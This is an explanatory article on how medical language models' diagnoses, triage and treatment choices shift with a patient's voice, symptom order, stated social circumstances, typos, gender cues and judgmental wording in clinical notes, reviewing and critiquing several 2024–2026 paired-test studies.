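# Narrative anchoring and social determinants of health in medical language models

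## Anchoring, social circumstances and medical language models

A medical language model is a computer program that takes in text about a person's health and writes text in reply. Clinicians and patients use these models to judge how urgent a problem is, list possible diagnoses, or choose a test or treatment. For the same illness, a model may give different answers depending on whether a doctor or the patient describes the case, what order the symptoms come in, and whether the text mentions that the patient has no insurance.

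Some of these changes are errors, while others are appropriate care. A heart attack is equally urgent whether or not the patient has insurance, but prescribing a drug does little good if the patient cannot afford it. To tell the two apart, researchers keep the illness the same, change one feature of the case description and check whether the answer changes.

### What a language model does in clinical decision support

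Clinical decision support is software that offers clinicians or patients a triage level (how urgently the patient needs care), diagnosis, test or treatment for a particular case. The US government's health IT office uses the term more broadly in *The Basics*, where it also includes automatic reminders, clinical guidelines and templates for writing notes. The FDA notes in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that people use the term broadly and in different ways.

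Language models work from prose, whereas most older tools of this kind work from coded fields such as a drug list, a lab value or a date of birth. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) explains for medical readers how developers build a language model in two steps. They first train the program to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then train it further on a smaller set of examples suited to the job. The user supplies a prompt, and the model continues it. Nothing in this procedure separates the medical facts from the rest of the prompt. The fever, the patient's wording and a remark about the rent all enter the model as one string of text, and any of them can change the output.

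The text in a model's prompt depends on where the model is used. In *Medmarks*, a large comparison of models on medical tasks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) list hospital administration, decision support and chatbots for patients among the uses people have explored. They add that clinicians already use models through both public services such as ChatGPT and tools inside electronic record systems. A tool inside the record mostly gets text that nurses and doctors wrote, while a patient chatbot gets the patient's own words.

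### Vignettes and the MedQA benchmark

Researchers have mostly tested these models on vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient's case like those in medical school exams, rather than on either kind of text. The usual source is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues assembled from real and mock licensing exams (*What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 2020). In one of its vignettes, a 27-year-old man comes to urgent care after three days of pain on urination. The text gives his temperature, pulse, blood pressure and urine findings, and mentions his diabetes, his mother's arthritis and unprotected sex on a recent trip. The model must choose the most likely cause from chlamydia, which is the correct answer, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis.

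The English part of MedQA has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 in the test set. Each has four options and one right answer, so guessing scores 25%. When Jin and colleagues had a sample of 100 questions sorted by type, 98 described a patient and two asked only for a fact. Schmidgall and colleagues estimated that about 5% of questions refer to a photograph that the dataset does not contain.

To run the test, a researcher gives the model the vignette and the options, tells it to reply with a single letter, and compares that letter with the answer key. The best program of 2020 got 36.7% right, and by 2024 the best published score was 90.2%. Warner and colleagues report a mean of 78.4% across the models they ran, many of them small. They think the leading systems have largely mastered the older question-answering tests.

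A high MedQA score shows that a model can choose the right option from a well-written vignette. But the exam writer has already done a good part of the clinical work by turning "it burns when I pee" into pain with urination, deciding which negative findings to report, and putting the history, examination and lab results in that order. MedQA presents only one version of each case, so accuracy on it cannot show whether the model would still answer correctly if the case were told differently.

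### Anchoring in psychology and in emergency departments

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described an effect they named anchoring. People often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it. They usually adjust too little, so different starting points lead to different estimates, each pulled toward its starting point.

In their best-known demonstration, experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of each subject to get a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect.

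A second experiment bears more directly on how a case unfolds. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The true value is 40,320. This time the students made their own anchor from the first few multiplications, so its size depended on the order of the numbers.

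*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* lists a triage label, a preliminary test result and another clinician's first impression as possible anchors in medicine. Most of the evidence on physicians comes from vignettes or small experiments, but Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 real visits to 104 facilities of the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2018. Every patient had heart failure and had come to an emergency department short of breath. Heart failure could explain the breathlessness, but so could a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that is dangerous and easy to miss.

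Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse typed a reason for the visit. The reason mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits and gave only something like "shortness of breath" in the rest. The researchers compared the two groups among visits to the same physician, adjusting for age, earlier clots, cancer, heart rate, severity of heart failure and other factors.

| Outcome, adjusted | Heart failure in the visit reason | Not in the visit reason |
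| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Blood test used to assess heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Physicians tested for a clot about a third less often when the nurse's line named heart failure, and took 15.5 minutes longer when they did test. Yet clots turned up about as often in both groups over the following month, as the bottom row shows. If the nurses had written "heart failure" only for patients who were less likely to have a clot, that group should have had fewer. This suggests that the label delayed the diagnosis without telling the physicians anything useful about the risk.

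The study by Ly and colleagues is good evidence of anchoring, but not proof. The confidence interval for the 30-day difference runs from roughly a fifth fewer clots to a third more, so it doesn't rule out a real difference in risk. Ly and colleagues also point out that a patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" may well tell the doctor the same thing, in which case the physicians were responding to the patient rather than the note. The notes weren't randomized, and the same patient couldn't be sent through the same department twice for comparison.

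### Social determinants of health

An account of an illness usually includes details of the patient's life. WHO's *Social determinants of health* (2025) defines these determinants, usually abbreviated SDoH, as "the conditions in which people are born, grow, work, live and age", together with the wider forces that shape those conditions, such as economic policy and social norms. In a clinic, they include income, housing, work, transport and insurance.

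The American version of the international disease classification gained codes for social circumstances, known as Z-codes, in 2015, but clinicians seldom enter them, according to *Applications of Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Rajwal, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a review of 142 studies. The information is in the free text of clinical notes instead. In *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, Bazoge, Constant dit Beaufils and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find social information in notes at Nantes University Hospital in France. The model found some for 95.8% of patients, whereas the diagnostic codes had it for 2.8%. The categories include marital status, children and smoking, which almost any social history mentions, so the gap for hardship alone could differ. *Large language models to identify social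 determinants of health* compared notes and codes for hardship in a small American sample. Text models identified 45 of the 48 patients whose notes mentioned an adverse circumstance, and the codes identified one.

The apparent size of the gap between notes and codes depends on which codes are counted. *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* covers 226 hospital visits, nearly all with social information in the notes. Codes for the specific circumstance appeared in 11 to 14 of them, depending on how far back the researchers searched, while a broad set of codes matched between 84 and 133. Forms have not made up for the missing codes either. *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* attributes this to time pressure, questionnaires that differ from one another, online portals that some patients cannot use, and patients'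 reluctance to disclose.

A language model that works from clinical notes regularly receives details of a patient's social circumstances, in whatever words the clinician or patient used, while a program that works from coded fields misses most of them.

### Three routes from the telling to the answer

The telling of a case can move an answer by way of its wording and voice, its order, or the social facts it states.

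A change in wording or voice alters the language but not the facts. A clinician writes "dyspnea on exertion" where a patient says "I have to stop halfway up the stairs". A retelling in a clinician's language is in the clinical voice, and a retelling in a patient's own language that reflects their social or cultural background is in a marked voice. Differences in clinicians' phrasing also count as changes in wording. A note that a patient "claims" to be in pain reports the same symptom as a note that the patient is in pain, but it adds doubt.

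Varying the order of details in a patient's account applies the blackboard experiment to medicine. The chief complaint, or reason for the visit, is usually the first thing a patient says, but it may be the most informative symptom or the least. A model has the whole prompt before it produces the first word of its reply, so it has no built-in reason to anchor on what comes first, as students did when they had five seconds to multiply, but whether it does so anyway has to be tested.

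Unlike a rephrased symptom, a stated social fact adds information. The fact that a patient sleeps in his car may be irrelevant to his diagnosis but matter a great deal for whether he can keep insulin cold, so a change in the model's answer is not necessarily a mistake.

Real speech mixes voice, social circumstances and clinical facts. A patient who says "I'd have come in Tuesday, but they dock my pay" is speaking in a marked voice while giving information about both their job and how long the illness has lasted.

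The term narrative anchoring dates from 2026. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) compared models' answers to exam cases retold in different voices, and used the term for when the clinical facts stay the same but a model's answer changes with how the case is told. *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (Choudhury and Saha, 2026) adopted the term for when a model seems to rely on the patient's way of speaking or social situation instead of the medical evidence.

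This is much broader than the original idea of anchoring. In 1974 the anchor was a starting value and the judgment was a numerical estimate. In the emergency department the anchor was a diagnosis in a nurse's note, which still had to come first. In narrative anchoring, the manner of the whole account influences the judgment, so nothing has to come first. The term still describes something that shouldn't matter affecting a judgment, but it no longer explains why this happens. Neither 2026 paper tests whether models start from an initial guess and adjust it too little, and Singh and colleagues suspect a failure of reading instead. The term is best taken as a label for a pattern in the answers, which an outsider can measure without knowing what happens inside the model.

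### A paired test on one case

Researchers measure these effects with paired tests, also called counterfactual tests, in which they give a model two or more versions of one case that differ in a chosen feature and compare the answers. Schmidgall and colleagues built an early one from MedQA by running each test question with and without one added sentence, for example that the patient is convinced of some wrong answer. The invented case below has two sentences in its basic form and covers all three routes.

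| Version | Text | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical voice | A 58-year-old man has had pressure in the center of his chest for two hours, spreading to his left arm. He is sweating and has no history of heart disease. | Nothing (baseline) |
| Marked voice | I'm 58, and for two hours it's been like a truck parked on the middle of my chest, and it runs down my left arm. I'm sweating through my shirt, and nobody ever told me I had heart trouble. | Wording and voice |
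| Reordered | A 58-year-old man is sweating and has no history of heart disease. He has had pressure in the center of his chest for two hours, spreading to his left arm. | Order |
| Social fact added | The clinical version, plus: He has no health insurance. | Stated social fact |

The researcher gives each version to the model in a fresh session and asks whether the man needs emergency care now, a visit today, an appointment this week, or rest at home. The right answer in every row is emergency care now. Suppose the model gets three rows right but picks "a visit today" for the marked voice. Lack of medical knowledge is then a poor explanation, because the model reached the right answer from the same facts in the other rows, and the wording may be the cause. Ly and colleagues had to compare thousands of different patients and adjust for the differences they could observe. If a model keeps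 no memory between sessions, the researcher can present the same patient to it four times.

Many models pick their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same text, so both 2026 papers used settings that made the models always choose the most probable continuation. The answer options must also stay in the same order throughout the comparison, because Warner and colleagues found that reordering them alone changes some models' choices, particularly those of smaller models and Grok 4. Measuring how often the problem occurs takes hundreds of cases.

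The hardest part of a retelling is keeping the facts the same. One retelling, only two sentences long, included "Nobody ever told me I had heart trouble", which is weaker than "has no history of heart disease" because a man who has not seen a doctor in twenty years could truthfully say it. Longer retellings leave more room for such errors. Singh and colleagues had every one of their retellings checked for missing facts, but they still warn that the versions differ in more than voice.

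## How a patient's way of speaking changes the diagnosis

One MedQA case concerns a 53-year-old shopkeeper. Over eight months he has become irritable and rude to customers, accused one of black magic, struggled with his finances and begun to forget the names of objects. He has no hallucinations. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a frontotemporal dementia, which usually affects behavior and language first.

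Singh and colleagues gave this case to 11 models in three voices. With the clinical voice, eight models chose Pick's disease and three chose Lewy body dementia, whose best-known sign is visual hallucinations. With a retelling full of metaphor and talk of family duty, eight chose Lewy body dementia and two chose Pick's disease. The man denies hallucinations in both versions, but in the retelling he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Singh and colleagues think the models treated the metaphor as a symptom.

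In the third version, the shopkeeper worries about copays and losing the shop, and he denies hallucinations without metaphor ("I ain't seeing things"). The complete exam vignette follows his account. Eight models still chose Lewy body dementia and two chose Pick's disease, so the phantoms alone can't explain their answers.

The clinical retelling keeps the facts but also supplies part of the diagnosis. In the exam text, the man is rude to customers and has trouble managing his finances. The clinical version calls this "social disinhibition" and "executive dysfunction", which are textbook terms for frontotemporal dementia. Some of the difference between voices may therefore come from the clinical version being easier to diagnose than the original, and not only from the patient's version being harder.

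### How the researchers built the retellings

The shopkeeper comes from NarrativeShield-SDoH, the dataset that Singh and colleagues made for this experiment. They searched MedQA for vignettes that ask about diagnosis, treatment or tests and include something the patient reported. They drew 1,000 of the 2,921 questions that qualified, keeping the same mix of exam stages and correct answer letters.

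Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models, then wrote each case in a clinical voice and two marked voices, one socioeconomic and one cultural. The clinical voice stays close to the exam's style. In the socioeconomic voice, the patient talks about the illness through money and work, and the cultural voice uses family, tradition and bodily metaphor. The researchers told the model not to use demographic labels or stock phrases such as "traditional herbal teas" in the marked voices. They set its temperature, which controls how often it picks something other than the most probable next word, to 0.25 for the clinical voice and 0.90 for the marked voices.

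A separate automatic auditor listed every fact in the original and checked that each appeared in some form in the retelling. Gemini rewrote any retelling that failed until all 3,000 passed. Three physicians (an attending, a resident and an intern) also rated how realistic the retellings of 100 questions were. Three language models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself, checked for added details that could change diagnosis or management.

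| Property of the retellings | Clinical | Socioeconomic | Cultural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length (the originals average 137 words) | 117 words | 261 words | 301 words |
| Age given explicitly as a number | 99.9% | 50.7% | 52.1% |
| At least one clinically relevant addition, range across judges | 23–61% | 86–94% | 79–91% |
| Complete original vignette attached | 0.2% | 8.4% | 5.1% |
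| Realism according to physicians, from 1 to 5 | 4.89 | 4.64 | 4.19 |

The physicians found no missing or altered fact in any of their 900 ratings. That is reassuring, but the check may have been lenient. In the socioeconomic version of the dementia case, for example, the shopkeeper's age appears only in the exam text attached at the end, not in his own account. An auditor looking for the fact anywhere in the text would still count it as present. The physicians also disagreed about realism, and one gave every retelling the top score. Singh and colleagues therefore treat the marked voices as controlled templates, not as descriptions of how any community speaks.

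### Results for twelve models

The main test used 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Singh and colleagues chose models of this kind because a hospital can run them on its own machines. Each model picked its answer without reasoning first.

| Model | Clinical | Socioeconomic | Cultural | Accuracy gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.8% | 50.4% | 54.5% | 14.3 |
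| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 66.7% | 55.4% | 51.4% | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 56.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.4% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.0% | 47.1% | 46.1% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.0% | 55.4% | 56.8% | 8.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 59.5% | 51.7% | 51.1% | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9% | 61.8% | 57.8% | 13.1 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B (medical) | 52.2% | 47.3% | 42.7% | 7.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7% | 58.6% | 56.2% | 8.3 |
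| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.2% | 59.9% | 59.0% | 7.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 75.2% | 65.3% | 61.8% | 11.7 |
| **Mean** | **63.5%** | **54.6%** | **53.1%** | **9.6** |

The accuracy gap is accuracy on the clinical voice minus mean accuracy on the two marked voices. Every model did worse on both marked voices than on the clinical voice, and 10 of the 12 did worst on the cultural voice. The average error rate rose from 36.5% on the clinical voice to 46.2% on the marked voices, a relative increase of 26%. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap is 8.2 to 11.0 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

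Larger models were more accurate overall, but their gaps were no smaller. Mistral Small, the largest at 24 billion parameters, has the fourth-largest gap. Medical training didn't clearly reduce the gap either, since MedGemma has the second-largest. But with only 12 models, the experiment could easily miss a modest benefit of size, and all 12 are far smaller than the strongest systems of 2026.

Limited evidence from a related question suggests that stronger models might do better. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) varied the language of the prompt instead of the patient's way of speaking. Two physicians scored the models' open-ended diagnostic reasoning on 180 bilingual vignettes. Only o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, showed no overall effect of language. This doesn't show whether o3 would also handle the shopkeeper's metaphors,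 but it is a reason not to assume that the 9.6-point figure applies to models that reason at length before they answer.

### Tests of rival explanations

The retellings differ in several ways besides voice, as the table of their properties shows. Singh and colleagues measured these differences and asked whether each could explain the gap.

Added content is the most obvious explanation for the gap, but it doesn't seem to be the cause. A patient who mentions a home remedy or an exposure gives the model a new detail that may point to a wrong answer. If such details caused the errors, retellings with more of them should show a larger gap. Under all three judges, the gap stayed about the same however many relevant details a retelling added. It was 9.4 points on the 344 questions where neither marked retelling added more than one. This is decent evidence, but it mostly compares many additions with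 few, because by the strictest judge's count only eight of the 1,000 questions had no relevant addition in either marked version.

The test for length has a similar limit. The gap was 9.4 points for the shorter half of the retellings and 9.8 for the longer half, so extra words within that range made little visible difference. But the marked retellings are on average more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and even the shorter half is probably well above 117 words.

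Age mattered somewhat, because many diagnoses depend on it and a patient speaking naturally may only hint at it. Each marked retelling that didn't give the age as a number added about 2.1 points to the gap. On the 299 questions where both marked versions gave the number, the gap was still 8.5 points. Singh and colleagues then kept only questions with an explicit age and at most one relevant addition per retelling. On those 106 questions the gap was 6.5 points, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 10.5. So the gap remains under both restrictions, though it may be a third smaller.

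A model might also have memorized MedQA, and so recognize a question in the clinical voice but not when a patient tells the story. The researchers found a gap between the two voices of 9.7 points on the 861 questions from MedQA's training portion and 9.0 points on the 139 from its test portion. This comparison rules out only a large effect, and a model could have memorized both portions, since the test portion has been public since 2020.

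An unplanned test came from 84 socioeconomic retellings in which Gemini had attached the whole original vignette after the patient's story, as it did for the shopkeeper. These retellings contained all of the exam text, yet the models scored 6.8 points lower on them than on the clinical versions. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that the added story itself interferes with the answer.

They called that evidence suggestive, and a stronger claim would not be justified because the 84 cases are not a random sample. The comparison is also with a separately written clinical retelling, not with the original vignette alone. If the clinical retellings are easier than the originals because they turn rudeness into "social disinhibition", some of the 6.8 points would appear even if the patient's story did no harm. Running the models on the 1,000 unaltered vignettes would show how much.

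### Temperature, narrator and what remains mixed together

The experiments did not separate the effect of voice from two further differences. Gemini wrote the marked voices at a much higher temperature, so they might be harder only because the writing is looser. It also wrote the clinical voice in the third person and the marked voices in the first. To isolate the effect of voice, the researchers needed a neutral paraphrase of each case, written at temperature 0.90 and matched for length. Without one, they described their result as sensitivity to these particular retellings and did not attribute it to voice alone.

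They left that control for later work because it would require new retellings and another check by clinicians. Until someone runs it, the higher temperature and the first-person narrator could each account for part of the 9.6 points. The 84 accidental cases can't separate the two effects, because Gemini also wrote those patients' stories in the first person and at the higher temperature.

Even that control would not show which part of a patient's wording matters. The marked voices combine metaphor, lay vocabulary, indirect statements and talk of money or family, and no experiment tests these features separately.

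They are also synthetic, and evidence from real varieties of English is much more limited. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) includes a 20-case test in which Llama 3.1 8B got 80% right in standard English, 65% in Nigerian Pidgin and 60% in Yoruba-inflected English. A second model, NatLAS, got 85% in standard English, 55% in Pidgin and 75% in Yoruba-inflected English. Each case counts for five percentage points, so Llama's drop in Pidgin amounts to three cases. Both models did worse outside standard English, but Llama scored lowest in Yoruba-inflected English and NatLAS in Pidgin, and the test is too small to establish which variety is harder.

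### Typos, tone and gender cues

Retelling a whole case changes many things at once. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered as little as possible. They started with 61 synthetic messages from cancer patients, each with a short summary of the patient's record, and 147 health questions posted on Reddit. They left out cases where the patient's sex matters medically.

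They then made nine altered versions of each case. They used simple rules to insert typos or extra spaces, change all letters to upper or lower case, or replace periods with exclamation points. They used a language model to swap or remove the patient's gender, make the patient sound unsure, or make the language more colorful. In one example, a cancer patient writes, "I've developed a rash on my arms and legs over the past few days." The colorful version begins with "Oh god" and ends the sentence with an exclamation point.

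Four models answered the messages: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med. Another program then recorded whether the advice in each reply was to manage at home, come in for a visit, or get a test or other resource. Because the models' advice varied somewhat even when the message did not, Gourabathina and colleagues ran the unaltered messages again and subtracted that variation. The table shows the remaining variation in advice about managing at home. The last column uses only cases with a clinician's answer.

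| Change to the message | Advice changed (points) | Switched to managing at home (points) | Switched wrongly (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Exclamation points | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
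| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Colorful language had the largest effect, which included sending home more people who should have sought care. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so other mistakes must have become rarer. A single accuracy figure would not have shown this shift.

It is less clear how reliable these numbers are. Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the experiment at temperature 0, where the models should give the same answer every time. They report that 24% of recommendations flipped on average. But their table lists the same 24% for unaltered messages, where by their own assumption nothing should flip, so the repeat does little to confirm the main result.

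Under most alterations, the models changed their advice about whether to come in for a visit more often for women than for men. They also more often advised women against a visit they needed. When the text had extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors on women's cases than on men's.

The researchers also removed all gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. No model guessed correctly more than 60% of the time, but the advice still differed between patients a model took for women and those it took for men. The gender a model guesses may influence its advice, or the guess may depend on the complaint. Among the cancer messages, GPT-4 gave urgent advice to none of the patients it took for women. This would happen if it treated women as less urgent, but also if it labeled urgent patients as men.

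In a further test, models diagnosed 1,333 exam and dermatology cases. The researchers presented each case as a vignette, a single question and answer, a longer simulated conversation, and a summary of that conversation. Average accuracy fell by 6.9 to 7.6 points in all four formats. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that conversation makes the problem worse, but accuracy fell by 7.5 points on the plain vignettes, about as much as on the conversations.

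The type of alteration made little difference. In the vignettes, typos reduced performance by 7.0 points and lower-case letters by 7.7. Lower-case letters add no tone or metaphor for a model to misread, so some of what looks like a reaction to a patient's way of speaking may be a reaction to any text that departs from the usual form. Gourabathina and colleagues describe their finding as general brittleness and don't claim that a given change will reliably push the advice in a given direction.

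### Are clinicians any steadier?

A person might also give different advice to a patient who writes "Oh god". Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The MedPerturb Dataset* by giving humans and models the same altered cases. They used 50 cancer messages and 50 Reddit questions, each in five versions: original, gender swapped, gender removed, uncertain and colorful. They added 100 exam and dermatology cases, each as a vignette, a simulated conversation and a summary, for a total of 800 texts.

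The human readers were 36 American medical students, though the paper mostly calls them clinicians. Three students read each text and answered the three yes-or-no questions about managing at home, a visit and resources. No student saw two versions of the same case. GPT-4, two Llama models and a larger Palmyra-Med answered the same questions three times each.

In cases with gender or style changes, the students recommended managing at home about 37 percentage points more often than the models did. The models almost never recommended it for the cancer patients and almost always recommended tests or referrals. The paper's main conclusion is that gender and style changes affected the models more than the students.

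That conclusion depends on a measure called mutual information, which captures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered one. The researchers calculated it as

MI = Σ P(a, b) · log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ],

where a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the altered version, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. They read a higher value as more stable judgment.

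Mutual information is also low when the answers hardly vary. A model that says yes to managing at home in 2% of cases and never changes an answer has a mutual information of 0.14 bits. A model that says yes in half the cases and changes 28% of its answers, equally in both directions, gets the same score. The models in this experiment said yes to managing at home almost as rarely as the first hypothetical model, so their low scores do not show that they changed their answers often.

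In the same paper, however, the students' majority answer about managing at home matched the models' in 38% of the original cancer messages and 94% of the colorful ones. On the Reddit questions, agreement rose from 54% to 84%. The models already almost never recommended home care for the cancer patients, so most of the increase there must have come from the students, who evidently became much more cautious when the language was colorful.

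The models' sensitivity to wording may have been justified. In one original message, a woman on chemotherapy says she almost passed out getting out of bed. In the colorful version, she also asks whether she should go to the emergency room. In the uncertain version, she only thinks she "might have almost passed out" and adds that it could be nothing. These edits were supposed to change only the style, but a sensible clinician would take both as information about how ill she is.

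Different students read the different versions, and they agreed with one another only moderately, so some of their apparent changes are differences between people. This puts the students at a disadvantage, which makes their higher scores on most comparisons more impressive. Still, the flaw in the measure is serious enough that MedPerturb leaves open whether people or models are steadier when only the style changes.

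When the researchers turned vignettes into simulated conversations and then into summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and asked for about 20% fewer resources. The models' average advice barely changed. The students may have been responding to missing information, which would not be a weakness. In one rash case, the summary omits the patient's age and sex and most of the physical examination.

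### Misreading the patient or lacking the knowledge

Singh and colleagues say their results are consistent with models misreading patients rather than lacking medical knowledge, but that confirming this requires separating the effect of voice from that of the generation settings. The paired design supports their reading up to a point. A model that chooses Pick's disease from the clinical version has learned to connect those findings with that disease. When told to rewrite the patient's story in clinical prose first, the same model also closes about half of the gap, so it can do at least part of the translation.

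But reading and knowledge are hard to separate here. The shopkeeper describes staring at a broom and being unable to find the word for it. Recognizing this as anomia, the loss of words for things, takes clinical knowledge as well as English. A model may strongly connect "anomia" with frontotemporal dementia, because textbooks constantly link them, but connect the broom with anomia much less strongly. That weaker connection could be called a reading failure or a gap in knowledge, and the experiments don't distinguish the two.

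Another explanation may be that models do best on text that looks like an exam. The losses from typos and lower-case letters fit this explanation. The 84 accidental cases fit it less well, because each contains a complete exam vignette and the models still did worse on them, although the long personal story at the start makes the whole text look little like an exam question. Testing models on unpublished cases, told first by real patients and then written up by their clinicians, would show whether the gap persists outside exam text.

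## Judgmental notes, leading questions and suggested diagnoses

The shopkeeper with dementia told his story in his own words, and nobody in the text commented on his credibility or suggested a diagnosis. Real medical text often contains both kinds of remark. A doctor hints in a note that a patient is exaggerating, a patient asks a question that assumes its own answer, or a patient's sister says the symptoms are probably nothing. These remarks don't change the illness, but some carry a little information about it, which makes it harder to decide how much a model should react to them.

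### Two notes about one patient

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is an experiment on three kinds of stigmatizing language, meaning wording in a medical record that doubts, blames or demeans the patient. In one example, the researchers wrote two versions of the record of a 48-year-old man with sickle cell disease who comes to an emergency department with severe pain in his arms and legs. Two hours later, he "still has 10/10 pain" in one version and "is insisting" that his pain is 10/10 in the other.

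| Kind of language | Neutral note | Judgmental note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubt | Range of motion testing "is limited by discomfort" | "Poor effort with range of motion testing" |
| Blame | He "has not yet scheduled the endoscopy" | He "failed to schedule the endoscopy" |
| Maligning | "Based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "Based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

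Huang and colleagues wrote a neutral note for each of four patients, who had sickle cell disease, cirrhosis, knee pain with obesity, or widespread pain that might be fibromyalgia. They then swapped in up to 21 judgmental words, phrases or sentences, seven of each kind. Some versions had 1, 4 or 7 insertions of a single kind, and others had a mix of 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21. Including the neutral original, each note had 15 versions. The researchers ran every version with 128 combinations of name, age, gender and race, for a total of 1,920 questions per model and condition. The sickle cell patient was always Black, so for that patient they varied sexual orientation instead of race.

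The model had to choose one of four actions, which the researchers scored by intensity.

| Patient | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sickle cell pain crisis | Ketorolac (not an opioid) | Morphine 4 mg, or hydromorphone 1 mg | Hydromorphone 4 mg |
| Knee pain with obesity | Continue the current plan | MRI scan, or referral to a surgeon | Both |
| Cirrhosis | Stress the importance of adherence | Also admit him to remove fluid, or refer him for transplant evaluation | All three |
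| Possible fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of adherence | Also offer pregabalin, or complete forms for his employer | All three |

The nine models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5.0. Huang and colleagues turned reasoning off in six of them and set it to the minimum in the three that always reason.

All nine models tended toward less intensive care after reading judgmental notes. One inserted phrase produced a statistically significant shift, and the shift kept growing as the number of phrases rose to seven. Phrases that cast doubt on the patient lowered treatment scores most. Scores fell most for the patient with possible fibromyalgia and least for the patient with sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest that fibromyalgia is especially exposed because no lab test can confirm it, so the model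 has little other evidence to use once the note casts doubt on the patient. Qwen and DeepSeek shifted most and GLM least. Longer reasoning reduced the effect in the models the researchers retested, and having the model clean up the note first worked less well.

These results come from only four patients. The 128 variants of each note differ mainly in the patient's identity, which had little effect, so they are more like repeated measurements of one case than 128 separate cases. The significance tests therefore show that the shift was consistent for these four patients, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would happen across a hospital's records.

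Huang and colleagues also compared judgmental wording with the demographic labels and found that wording had a far larger effect. The comparison shows that these models reacted little to the labels in these four cases, but the paper goes too far in concluding that the main source of unfair AI care is moving from explicit prejudice to subtler prejudice in wording. A new name or race changes a few words, while the most judgmental note changes 21 passages, and none of the labels concerned income, housing or insurance.

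The models also filled in a ten-item questionnaire about attitudes toward patients, with items such as how much the reader respects the patient and how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort. Every model answered less favorably after a judgmental note, for all four patients. Ratings fell most for the sickle cell patient, whose treatment changed least. Huang and colleagues infer that the model's internal representation of the patient has deteriorated, but they examined only the answers. Another item is how likely the patient is to ignore medical advice, and a reader who has just learned that he refuses treatment has good reason to rate him worse on it.

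### Does a lower score mean worse care?

The treatment scale measures intensity, and more treatment isn't always better. In the sickle cell case, the top score goes to giving four times as much hydromorphone as the next-highest option, to a man who is asleep but easy to wake and isn't keeping his oxygen mask on. He may need that much, since he is in severe pain and already takes large doses of opioids at home, but too much could suppress his breathing. In the knee case, a doctor could reasonably order the scan first and decide about surgery afterward, but that choice would get only half marks.

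The paired design answers part of this objection. The man is asleep in both notes, so worry about his breathing can't explain why a model would give him a lower dose after reading the judgmental one. If the dose after the neutral note was too high, the lower dose may have been better, even though the model chose it for a bad reason.

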